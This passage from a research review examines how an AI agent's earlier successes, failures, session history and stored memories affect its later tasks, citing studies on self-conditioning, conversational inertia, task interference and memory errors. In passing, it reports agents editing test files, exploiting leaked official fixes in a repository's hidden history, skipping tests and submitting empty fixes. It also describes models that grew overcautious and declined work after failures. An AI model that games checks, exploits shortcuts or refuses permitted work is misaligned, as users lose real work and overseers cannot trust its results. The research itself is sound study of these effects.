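The model could learn about its ability from its earlier results, which is legitimate when the tasks draw on the same skill. For example, an agent that has failed at four payments out of five has good reason to expect trouble with the sixth. The model could also imitate its earlier text, because language models tend to continue the patterns in their input. Or it could continue the role of an agent that fails. In ordinary writing, a transcript full of mistakes is usually followed by more mistakes, so a model trained to predict text may make another mistake.

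These explanations lead to different predictions. If the agent is learning from its earlier results, a short summary of them should affect it about as much as the full conversation, and the results should change its confidence without making it worse at the job. If it is imitating its earlier replies, it needs to see the replies themselves, and its new answers should resemble them whether they were right or wrong. If it is playing the role of an agent that fails, it should make new mistakes of many kinds. This last explanation most clearly predicts that failing at an invoice task would make the agent worse at a later code review.

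### Accepting and refusing paid work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) contains the best test of whether a model learns from its own successes and failures. The model plays a contractor and receives nine offers in a row, each to write a Python function. For each offer, it states how likely it is to succeed, then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code and learns the result, earning $1 if the code is correct and losing $1 if not. Everything stays in the conversation.

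The researchers drew the jobs from 271 that every model in the original test could solve and 193 that none could. Nine jobs can be solvable or unsolvable in 2⁹ = 512 different orders, and each model went through all of them. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable jobs and a share b of the unsolvable ones, then

average profit per offer = (a − b) / 2

A model that accepts every job therefore earns nothing, while one that accepts all the solvable jobs and no others earns 50 cents. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable jobs and 30% of the others earns 20 cents.

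Only some models adjusted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptances to about half of all offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning roughly nothing, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident, predicting success more than half the time.

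The models that earned more did so mainly by becoming more cautious in general. Most became only slightly better at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones, and several smaller models became worse at it. Because the models were risk-averse, a small drop in confidence made them refuse many more offers.

This is mostly learning rather than contamination. All the jobs were of the same kind, so a failure was evidence about how hard they were and how much the model could trust its own estimates. The models didn't know that half the jobs were solvable, or that the order of solvable and unsolvable jobs didn't help predict the next one.

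The instructions also encouraged caution by describing an earlier failure as a sign of overconfidence and telling the model to be "more judicious in the future". Another reminder to reflect on past results followed every contract. The experiment therefore shows which models can use their record when told to, but not which would do so unprompted. It also had no control with a neutral history, such as nine contracts with the results hidden, so the repeated reminders may account for some of the change.

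Ungraded work can instead raise a model's confidence. After each step of a longer programming task, Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chances of success, without having told them whether their work so far was any good. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, and their confidence slowly rose even on tasks that they eventually failed.

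### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's record might also change how well it works. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that requires almost no judgment. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total:

S(t) = S(t − 1) + D[k(t)]

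Here k(t) is the word on turn t, D gives its number and S(t) is the new total.

Even a constant error rate makes long tasks hard. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, its chance of completing t turns without a mistake is pᵗ. With p = 0.99, that chance falls to 50% after 69 turns. In the experiment, however, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but in more than half of its runs it made a mistake within 15 turns.

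Sinha and colleagues rewrote models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. An error-free history of the same length served as the control. With that history, the largest models were still nearly perfect, but their accuracy dropped as the share of errors rose. This happened even with Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model makes more errors because its input contains its own earlier errors.

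Simple copying is an unlikely explanation, since an old total is rarely even close to the right answer for a new sum. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts toward "a personality that makes errors", which matches the idea that it continues a failing role. Their experiment can't show how general that role is, because the models never moved on to a different task. Nobody told the models that their answers were wrong, either. The office agent, by contrast, is explicitly told that it failed, and its next task has nothing to do with currencies.

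Sinha and colleagues found that thinking before answering removed the effect in the models they tested. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before each reply were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever text it has. Another possible reason they give is that the software deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found no references to earlier answers.

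Another remedy, telling models to check their previous total, helped some of them at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. Keeping only the most recent turns worked better, though it suits tasks like this one, where the latest total contains all the relevant information.

The evidence for self-conditioning in working agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed a published collection of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate from descriptions of the failures that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of those on ALFWorld's household tasks, 33% on a simulated web shop and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. No one reran the tasks with the earlier mistakes removed, so the agents may have repeated mistakes simply because the tasks were too hard for them.

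### Wrong answers to the same problem

Later work found that a wrong earlier attempt at the same problem can affect even reasoning models. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from strong open models, so most of the models tested were seeing another model's mistakes. The researchers chose problems that those strong models solved only some of the time.

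The table shows how often five of the models were right, averaged over 60 problems from mathematics competitions.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The strongest models lost only a few points, while GPT-OSS-20B lost about two thirds of its accuracy. Correct solutions in the same place generally helped, so extra length is not the main reason for these losses.

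Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to show that the models were imitating the wrong solutions they had seen. In this puzzle, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and each answer can be drawn as a tree of operations. The researchers measured how similar two answers were by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After seeing a wrong attempt, the models gave answers that were more similar to it than the answers they gave without seeing it.

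Even when the attempt was labeled as wrong, accuracy still fell on most of the tests, and the new answers still resembled the old one. In cases where the model itself had concluded that the attempt was wrong, the two Nemotron models regained most of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no attempt, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from one round to the next, whereas a majority vote among independent answers raised it.

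In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) presented wrong answers as the model's own replies, then asked the same question again without saying that anything was wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate on 43 problems about shapes, with an average drop of 37%. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by a similar amount (39%).

Small open models mostly repeated the planted mistake. On multiple-choice science questions, the researchers picked one of the three wrong options at random and attributed it to the model. When Gemma 2 9B then answered wrongly, it chose that option 70% of the time after two repetitions and 99% after ten, compared with the 33% expected if it picked among the wrong options at random.

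Models also repeat correct answers, which suggests that they are imitating their earlier replies rather than taking on the role of an agent that fails. Nam and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a working program, presented as its own earlier reply, and asked it for a solution 50 times. On three of five problems it wrote the same program every time, whereas without the example it had written between 3 and 27 different programs.

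Training can reduce the harm. Nam and colleagues put false earlier answers into the practice problems and rewarded the model for getting the right answer anyway. When shown three earlier mistakes, Gemma 2 2B averaged 46% on three reasoning tests after this training, compared with 29% after the same training without the mistakes. The training did not reliably help models correct mistakes they had actually made, which are harder to fix because models often make them on problems they can't solve.

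None of these results shows an unrelated outcome influencing a later decision. An earlier answer to the same question is normally some evidence about the right one, and a user who asks again without complaint may seem to have accepted it. The models gave that evidence far too much weight, even when the answer had already been labelled wrong in the prompt.

### When reasoning protects a model

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning. The study examined long answers from more than 50 models to problems with only one correct solution, such as multiplying matrices, and scored each item in an answer separately. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Ordinary and reasoning models showed the same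 pattern, and the paper concludes that both "lack the resilience to previous mistakes".

That comparison is weak evidence that early mistakes cause later ones, because a hard problem produces both. The scoring also matches items by position, so if a model leaves out one item, everything after it moves up a place and can count as wrong.

Amit and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that avoids both difficulties. The model had to replace each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, and C with G). They changed letters it had already written and had it write the next one again. Making correct letters wrong lowered the chance of a correct next letter by an average of 23 percentage points, and correcting wrong ones raised it by 12. Earlier mistakes therefore cause later ones within an answer. But the comparison between reasoning and ordinary models comes from the unedited answers,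 so it doesn't establish that reasoning models are equally vulnerable.

The results may be consistent if the effect of an earlier error depends on when the model can think and whether the error offers something to reuse. Qwen3 thought before every turn of the running sum, when the earlier mistakes were already in its input. A reasoning model that writes one long answer thinks before it starts writing, so after a slip it can't think again before the next item. In the competition problems, the models could think after seeing the error, but the error was a plausible route to the answer they needed. The instruction to check the error did not cause the harm, since Cheng and colleagues found that checking reduced the harm somewhat.

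The difference in difficulty may also matter. Someone adding up numbers can easily ignore a wrong total and start again from the problem's text, but a competition problem has no such simple procedure. This account is a conjecture, because none of the studies varied these conditions one at a time. If it is right, a rejected invoice should have little effect on a model that thinks before reviewing code, because the invoice contains no solution to borrow.

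### Attention to earlier replies

Imitation can also trap an agent that acts rather than answers questions. In a maze, for instance, it may keep trying the same kind of move even though walls keep blocking it. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when producing the next one.

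Wan and colleagues found that when a model generates a token in a new reply, it gives unusually high weight to tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies. For the tenth token, for example, it draws heavily on tokens around the tenth position in each previous reply. As the conversation grew, the share of attention on the model's own replies increased, while the share on the user's messages stayed about the same. They call the resulting tendency of the model to repeat itself *conversational inertia*. Attention alone doesn't prove that a model is copying, since it shows only which tokens the model draws on.

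Their remedy is to train the model to prefer what it would have done with less history. At each step, the model proposes one action with the whole conversation in view and another with only the recent part. If the two differ, they become a training example, in which the short-history action is the better one. The training then minimizes

loss = −log σ(β[r(short) − r(long)])

where r(a) = log(π(a) / π₀(a)) measures how much more likely action a has become in the trained model π than in the original model π₀, given the short history in both cases. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the short-history action gains probability relative to the other. The method requires no record of which action actually worked.

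A simpler remedy is to delete old turns. Wan and colleagues let the history grow to 12 rounds, cut it back to the latest round and let it grow again. The table shows the average score of Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, across eight simulated environments, including mazes, household tasks and online shopping.

| History that the agent keeps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54.4 | 59.0 |
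| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| Latest rounds plus a summary of older ones | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Latest rounds, with regular deletion | 68.9 | 72.5 |

The full history gave the worst results, although it contained the most information. Adding a summary was no better than deletion alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing the old replies. The training itself helped Llama 3.1 8B very little (from 59.2 to 59.8 with regular deletion). Deletion is a disadvantage when a task depends on something the agent saw long ago.

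These experiments stayed within single tasks. Deleting old turns shortens the context and removes errors, anything the agent might imitate, and any record of an earlier failure, so an improvement after deletion could be due to any of these changes.

Inertia, a model's tendency to follow its earlier reasoning, doesn't seem to depend on how well the earlier work went. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user adds details or corrects a mistake in the original request. They had GPT-4o rate how closely a model's final answer followed the reasoning in its previous reply. The ratings were about equally high whether the final answer was right or wrong. In cases where the model usually succeeded if it had all the details at once, GPT-4o judged that 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers came from earlier replies rather than a new mistake.

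Such inertia would be carryover but not contamination, because a successful invoice would affect the code review as much as a rejected one. To detect contamination, an experiment has to compare code reviews that follow a successful invoice with those that follow a rejected one.

### Failure at a different kind of task

There is very little direct evidence that success or failure at one kind of task changes a model's confidence, effort or caution at another. Barkan and colleagues offered only Python jobs, Sinha and colleagues used the same sum throughout, and both Cheng and colleagues and Nam and colleagues returned to the same problem. Wan and colleagues cite research in which models did worse after switching tasks within a conversation, but the switch itself could cause interference, whether the earlier task had gone well or badly.

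This gap matters for the claim that agents develop *learned helplessness*. The term comes from experiments on dogs that the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. Dogs that had received electric shocks they couldn't stop often made no attempt to escape later shocks, even though they could have. Dogs that could stop the same shocks did escape later ones, so the failure to escape came from the lack of control and not from the shocks alone.

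A comparable test for agents would give two of them the same number of rejected payments. One could have avoided the rejections by working differently, while the other would have failed whatever it did. Both agents would then be given a code review they were able to do. If only the second agent gave up early or refused the job, the comparison with helpless animals would have some support. Without such a test, other explanations remain possible. An agent that repeats a useless action may be copying its own earlier actions, and one that stops early may have misjudged its progress.

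The contract experiment comes closest to showing that failures on unrelated tasks affect later decisions, since some models attempted fewer jobs after failing. But the jobs drew on the same skill, the instructions recommended caution, and refusing more jobs was profitable. Heavy losses also did not make the models more reluctant at a given level of confidence, and most were less averse to risk once they were more than $2 down, accepting jobs with a lower stated chance of success.

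An agent could still become stuck being too cautious without anything like helplessness. In the contract experiment, a model that declined a job never found out whether it could have succeeded. A model that became overcautious after a few early failures would therefore see few results that could restore its confidence. The office agent faces the same problem if a failed invoice leads it to refuse code reviews, because it will get no evidence that it could have done them well.

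## Many tasks in one session

An office agent keeps changing tasks, and the change itself can affect its work even when everything before it went well. Researchers first measured this in chats. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, showed four models a history of six finished tasks of one kind, such as summarizing news, and then asked a question of another kind, such as abstract algebra. They reasoned that such a history should not affect the answer, and measured how far it did with

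τ = average of ln [P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h)]

Here u is the new request, h is the history, and r* is the model's most probable answer without the history. If the history makes no difference, τ is zero. When Mistral 7B switched from summaries to algebra, τ was 3.13, so the history typically made r* about 23 times less likely.

After the summaries, accuracy in algebra fell by 23% for Mistral 7B, 19% for Llama 2 7B, 10% for GPT-3.5 and 8% for GPT-4, relative to their accuracy with no history. The estimates are rough, with a margin of 11 points either way for GPT-3.5. Some switches helped, and Mistral's accuracy in algebra rose by 12% after six movie reviews. When the models switched to judging movie reviews, accuracy changed by less than 3% in all but one case. Gupta and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how much the two tasks differed and how much accuracy fell.

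Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, repeated the test with newer models and added tasks with images. After five text-only examples, scores on image tasks were 19% to 43% lower than after five examples of the same image task. Scores on text-only tasks were only 1% to 8% lower when the five examples came from an image task instead of the same text task. This comparison keeps the number of examples equal, but it can't show whether the unrelated examples did harm or just failed to help. Five good captions show a model what a caption should look like, so even if five text examples had no effect, a model given them would score lower than one given the captions.

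Both teams filled every history with correct answers, so their results are about switching between tasks and can't show how an earlier failure affects a later task.

### Whole benchmarks without a reset

Agents also leave behind files and changed settings. Froger and colleagues ran the same tasks from two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, both in separate fresh sessions and one after another in shared sessions. GAIA2 tests a personal assistant on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and contacts. The researchers grouped its 255 tasks into 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks. SWE-Bench Pro consists of real software problems, and they used 420 of these from 11 code repositories, with up to 40 in a session.

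On GAIA2, the researchers ordered the tasks so that a correct solution to one never made a later one impossible, but they let the agent's mistakes persist. On SWE-Bench Pro, they restored the repository to the right version before each problem, so a bad fix disappeared from the code but the conversation about it remained.

The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded. The last column shows the change in the percentage of tasks that an agent solved in every run, with five runs per task on GAIA2 and three on SWE-Bench Pro.

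| Tasks and model | Fresh sessions | Shared session | Change | Change in tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 search, Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 86.2 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| GAIA2 search, GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 92.1 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| GAIA2 search, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 | 76.0 | −5.3 | −16.3 |
| GAIA2 execution, Opus 4.6 | 83.2 | 80.2 | −3.0 | −6.3 |
| GAIA2 execution, GPT-5.4 | 70.9 | 68.2 | −2.7 | −13.7 |
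| GAIA2 execution, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1 | 63.8 | −6.3 | −8.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 | 51.0 | 50.2 | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 | −0.2 | −7.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4 | 44.3 | −6.1 | −10.7 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their fresh-session results, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost an average of 5.9 percentage points. DeepSeek's loss on the execution tasks could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +1. The evidence for its other two losses is stronger.

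Consistency, the share of tasks an agent solves in all three attempts, fell in eight of the nine cases, including several where the average barely moved. Two agents with the same average can differ widely in consistency. If one always solves the same half of its tasks and another has an even chance on every task, both average 50%, but the first solves 50% of its tasks in all three attempts and the second only 12.5% (0.5³).

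A shared session could make an agent less consistent because the same software problem follows different actions and mistakes in each run, and this history may help in some runs and hurt in others. Froger and colleagues give no confidence intervals for consistency, and the nine cases are not independent, since all three models did the same tasks. Even so, a test for contamination that measures only average accuracy could miss such effects.

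### What agents reuse

All three models wrote 20% to 60% fewer output tokens in shared sessions. On GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was full. On SWE-Bench Pro the models looked at 24% to 32% fewer files and started editing sooner, presumably because they had already seen the code. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost almost no accuracy by doing less work. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its output the most and often committed early to broad changes. It edited existing test files 542 times in shared sessions, compared with 56 in fresh ones.

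On GAIA2 the agents also wrote more Python scripts, which stayed on disk for later tasks. One was the contacts script that stops at 130 records, so a search with it silently misses any contacts beyond that. Another agent wrote a safer version that kept fetching records until it had the total number reported by the contacts application.

Froger and colleagues examined 1,574 runs in which an agent used a script to page through records. Agents succeeded in 77.2% of runs with a fixed limit and 86.7% of runs with a check for completeness. Some of this gap may come from differences in the tasks and models. For example, a weaker model might write more careless scripts and also fail more often for other reasons.

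The script's hidden limit is an example of carryover, not contamination, because the script misses the same contacts whether the task that produced it succeeded or failed. An early success might encourage an agent to trust the script, but this comparison doesn't test that.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) reports a similar problem and a remedy. The agent wrote scripts to work out the rules of puzzle games that come without instructions. In one game, the effect of a left-right control reversed at level 5 and again at level 6. In all three runs compared, the agent kept using the level 4 direction at level 5, where it was wrong. In two runs, it then rewrote its script so that the agent had to supply the direction each time, and it found the right one within a few actions at level 6. In the third, it only replaced the stored value and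 was wrong again at level 6.

Agents can also reuse an unintended shortcut across tasks. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration error left the official fixes in the repository's hidden history. The agents found them during the early tasks and were solving every problem by the third task. None used the shortcut in fresh sessions.

### Keeping more of the history, or less

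DeepSeek's losses do not seem to come from compaction, where a summary can drop something that a later task needs. Froger and colleagues tested this on SWE-Bench Pro by raising the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, which let a session keep up to 900,000 tokens of its original history. Sessions then needed about one summary at most, whereas GPT-5.4 had typically needed seven. Accuracy fell for every model. GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points and Opus 4.6 lost 7.1, which put both below their fresh-session results, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1.

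Lost information therefore can't be the main cause. With a longer history, a model has more old material to search and more chances to use the wrong part. The models also wrote even less with the larger window, so they may have relied more on existing assumptions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

On GAIA2, a very small context window of 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions, because the agent sometimes had to summarize its context in the middle of a task. Summaries also removed some of the knowledge that had saved the agent effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek's output rose from 29% of its fresh-session level just before a summary to 46% just after, with no detectable change in its success rate.

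Deleting history has had mixed results in studies of single long tasks. According to *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models tracking a changing state over 100 turns lost their accuracy within about 20 turns when they kept the full history, but not when they received a verified summary of the current state. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), replacing a model's earlier replies with neutral text raised its later performance by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 2,973 conversations.

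*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that agents did worse with a shortened history. Nine mostly older models carried out long chains of steps, each depending on the ones before. Every doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with a shortened one. One doubling would therefore reduce an 80% success rate to 72% with the full history and 67% with the shortened one. An error in the agent's own record of a chain spoils every later step, which may be why the verified summary worked better.

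A finished task is safer to delete than an earlier step of the current one. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, built a system that makes use of this difference. As the agent works, it marks each stretch of its history as exploration or action, and names the exploration that each action relied on. Whenever the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, a program deletes material in a fixed order:

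1. It starts with the oldest finished action, since any edited file is still on disk.
2. When no finished actions remain, it turns to the oldest exploration that no remaining action relied on.
3. Within each stretch it removes bulky search results first, then smaller tool results, and finally the whole stretch. In an exploration, it removes the agent's reasoning before any of these.

The program never deletes the user's messages. It doesn't use a language model for the deletion, so it can't introduce the errors that a model might write into a summary.

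With this system, GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, in one session. It solved 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% in fresh sessions. On three other benchmarks, the two methods differed by at most three points, in either direction. Most Terminal-Bench tasks are largely unrelated to one another, so this session is more like the office agent's than like a session spent in a single code repository.

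These results don't show that the deletion system was responsible, because Semenov and Dorofeev didn't run any benchmark in a single session without it. GPT-5.4 also held steady in the Meta experiments, which used ordinary summaries. The system might also keep the wrong part of a failure. After the invoice task, it could delete the rejected payment and the currency details, but it would keep the employee's message that the job had failed.

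### Training in long sessions

Most agents are trained by reinforcement learning on isolated tasks, each starting with an empty history. Froger and colleagues developed an alternative, Seq-RL, and tried it on Muse Glimmer-30B. They first had the original model work until it had about 100,000 tokens of history, then froze that history. The model being trained made eight attempts at continuing from the frozen history through six more tasks. Training then made the model more likely to write what it had written in the more successful attempts.

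The reward for each task also depends partly on the tasks that follow it. If rᵢ is the score on task i, the reward is

Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average score on the later tasks)

The reward for the sixth task is its own score. On an earlier task, a perfect solution earns 0.91 if the later tasks average 0.4, and 0.97 if they average 0.8. The agent therefore has a small incentive to leave files and notes that help with later tasks.

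The researchers trained the model only on assistant tasks like those in GAIA2, then tested it on SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for five versions of the model. All but the first were trained on the same 9,600 tasks.

| Training | Fresh sessions | Shared session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| One task at a time, no history | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
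| One task at a time, after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL: six tasks in a row, after a long history | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

The original model had a gap of 20.2 points in shared sessions. Ordinary training did not help, leaving a gap of 21.9 points, while Seq-RL reduced it to 6.0. Most of this improvement came from training with a long history, which alone reduced the gap to 6.3 points. Training on several tasks in a row mainly reduced the agent's output, with the full method using 21% to 41% fewer output tokens across the benchmarks. The reward for later tasks may also have helped a little, but the evidence is weak.

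Seq-RL also made the agent check its work more often. As a session went on, the untrained model almost stopped running tests and submitted more empty fixes, which accounted for roughly 30% of its decline. It averaged 1.1 rounds of testing per problem in a shared session, compared with 2.7 after Seq-RL. Froger and colleagues have tried the method on only one model. Larger models may gain less, especially those that already lose little in shared sessions.

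### Irrelevant work and irrelevant opinions

Tasks in the same repository share useful facts, but some researchers have deliberately filled an agent's history with irrelevant material. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split web tasks into two halves. After the agent finished the first half, they inserted records of unrelated browsing until the history was between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens long, then asked the agent to do the second half.

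GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the second halves without the inserted records and 2.7% with the longest history. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Many failing agents carried on with the last inserted task. For example, when asked for a map of a Six Flags amusement park after a record about restaurants on Yelp, an agent tended to keep looking for restaurants.

The test made this mistake more likely because the browser was still open at the page where the last inserted task had ended, and because the researchers worded the second half so that only an agent that remembered the first could understand it. The drop therefore reflects both distraction and forgetting. A request to review a code change states what the agent has to do, so the office agent should be less likely to go back to the invoice.

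In *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) presented an agent with an argument about an unrelated subject before giving it a web research task. The agent first gave its opinion on a question such as whether social media platforms should be liable for what users post. It then read one sentence in favor of the opposite view and answered three follow-up requests about it. Next, the researchers announced a completely different topic and gave the agent the research task. The table shows averages for GPT-4.1 Nano from a later version of the paper.

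| Before the research | Duration | Searches | Websites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added conversation | 83 seconds | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Neutral conversation | 61 seconds | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Persuasive conversation | 96 seconds | 3.1 | 2.4 |

Agents spent 56% longer on research after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one, and covered 16% more websites. But compared with no added conversation, the neutral one shortened the research by about a quarter, while the persuasive one lengthened it by only 15% and left the number of websites almost unchanged. The size of the effect, and for some measures its direction, depends on whether the persuasive conversation is compared with a neutral one or with none.

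Whether the agent had changed its mind also made little difference. Agents spent 95 seconds on the research if they had accepted the new opinion and 98 seconds if they had not, with similar numbers of searches. The conversation therefore seems to have altered the later work through something other than the change of opinion.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, emphasized a different result. The agent made 27% fewer searches when the prompt said it believed a claim than when the prompt called it neutral. But the prompt describing the belief also told the agent that it "should influence how you frame issues, evaluate tradeoffs, and judge what is reasonable". That is an instruction for the current task, so the result isn't evidence that an earlier conversation affected the agent's later behavior.

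### Success and failure within a session

Jeong and colleagues come closer to testing an irrelevant influence than the benchmark experiments do, because an opinion about social media is no evidence about a research task. But adopting an opinion is neither a success nor a failure, so their study doesn't test the effect of earlier outcomes. The other studies of agents don't test it either, because they varied how much history an agent had, or whether it had any, but not how the earlier tasks turned out. DeepSeek's 5.9-point difference could come from the length of its sessions, its tendency to skip checks, mistakes left in the phone's applications or a reaction to earlier failures.

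Seq-RL leaves the same question open. Only about a quarter of the tasks in its frozen histories had succeeded, so the model trained mostly in sessions full of failures. It may have learned to work well despite those failures, or just to handle long histories. Training another copy of the model on equally long histories of successful tasks would help distinguish the two.

The existing sessions might already contain some evidence of whether one outcome affects the next. Froger and colleagues ran each sequence several times, so an agent sometimes reached a problem after solving the previous one and sometimes after failing at it. Comparing its results in the two cases would hold the task and its position in the sequence constant. The agent's own view of each result would matter more than the official grade, because an agent that wrongly believes it fixed a bug starts the next problem thinking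 it succeeded. The runs' histories would still differ in other ways, because a run that fails at one problem may have gone wrong much earlier.

SWE-Bench Pro would suit this comparison better than GAIA2. In SWE-Bench Pro, a failed fix disappears from the code before the next problem begins, but a failed GAIA2 task can leave a wrong appointment in the calendar, which makes the next task harder for reasons unrelated to the agent's judgment. Even on SWE-Bench Pro, a failure may show that the agent has misunderstood the repository, which is relevant to the next problem in the same code.

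## Memories from other tasks

Even if the office agent reviews the picture code in a fresh session, it can still recall the failed invoice from its memory. The failure affects the review only if the agent saves a record of it, retrieves that record and lets it influence the verdict, and each of these steps can go wrong.

### How a stored record misleads

Many agents record the outcome of a run only as success or failure. A run can contain dozens of actions, and the label doesn't show which ones caused the result, so a model that writes a lesson from the run has to guess. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong guess on ALFWorld's household tasks. An agent using ExpeL's method had a rule that a lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The run that the rule came from contradicted it, but the agent received only the rule, followed it, and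 failed a task it could solve without memory.

Retrieval can then pick the wrong record, because tasks that need opposite actions can have similar descriptions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STRATA*, give the example of heating tin until it melts and cooling tin until it solidifies. Their memory system therefore compares more than the text:

score = 0.40 c + 0.25 d + 0.30 t + 0.05 w

Here c is the request's cosine similarity to a description of what the memory does, and d is its cosine similarity to a description of when the memory applies. The share of labels, such as "heat" or "tin", that the request and the memory have in common is t, and w measures shared words. The system ignores any memory that scores below 0.35.

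The invoice memory could still get through with this score. Suppose c and d are both 0.5, the memory is labeled "approve" and "invoice", and the request is labeled "approve" and "code". They share one of three distinct labels, so the score is at least 0.20 + 0.125 + 0.10 = 0.425.

Finally, the agent may follow the record too closely. Zhu and colleagues tested Hermes, an open-source agent with a simple memory, on science tasks that involve finding living things. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, although an agent without memory solved these tasks. They attribute the scores to Hermes copying steps from a similar-looking task with an opposite goal.

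Lee and colleagues estimated how often each kind of mistake occurs. They collected 355 failures by agents with memory on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three runs without it. A language model then compared the failed and successful runs. It traced 52% of the failures to a memory that the agent had followed:

- In 20% of all the failures, the memory was wrong.
- In 12%, the memory was valid but the agent applied it where it didn't belong.
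- In 13%, the agent misused a valid memory.
- In 8%, the agent followed one memory when it had a better one.

The second group is the closest to the invoice case. The model found no link to memory in the other 48%, and many of those failures may be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had solved in most of its earlier runs. Counting every new failure as harm from memory would therefore exaggerate the harm.

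### Experience-following

Xiong and colleagues studied copying in three agents: one that writes code to answer questions about health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks in network traffic. They found that when a new task closely resembled one retrieved from memory, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, a pattern they call *experience-following*. This helps if the stored run was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may repeat the error and save its new run, which later tasks can then copy.

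The correlation alone is weak evidence, because the researchers compared running averages, and both kinds of similarity can rise as a memory grows. A control experiment with the driving agent is more convincing. The agent retrieved the same records, but the researchers replaced its stored answers with correct ones. It did better with the corrected records from the start, and the gap widened over time if the agent stored every run, so errors in the records were hurting its performance and new runs were making the problem worse.

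The table shows the three agents' success rates under four rules for adding records. Most of these tests used GPT-4o mini, an older small model.

| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
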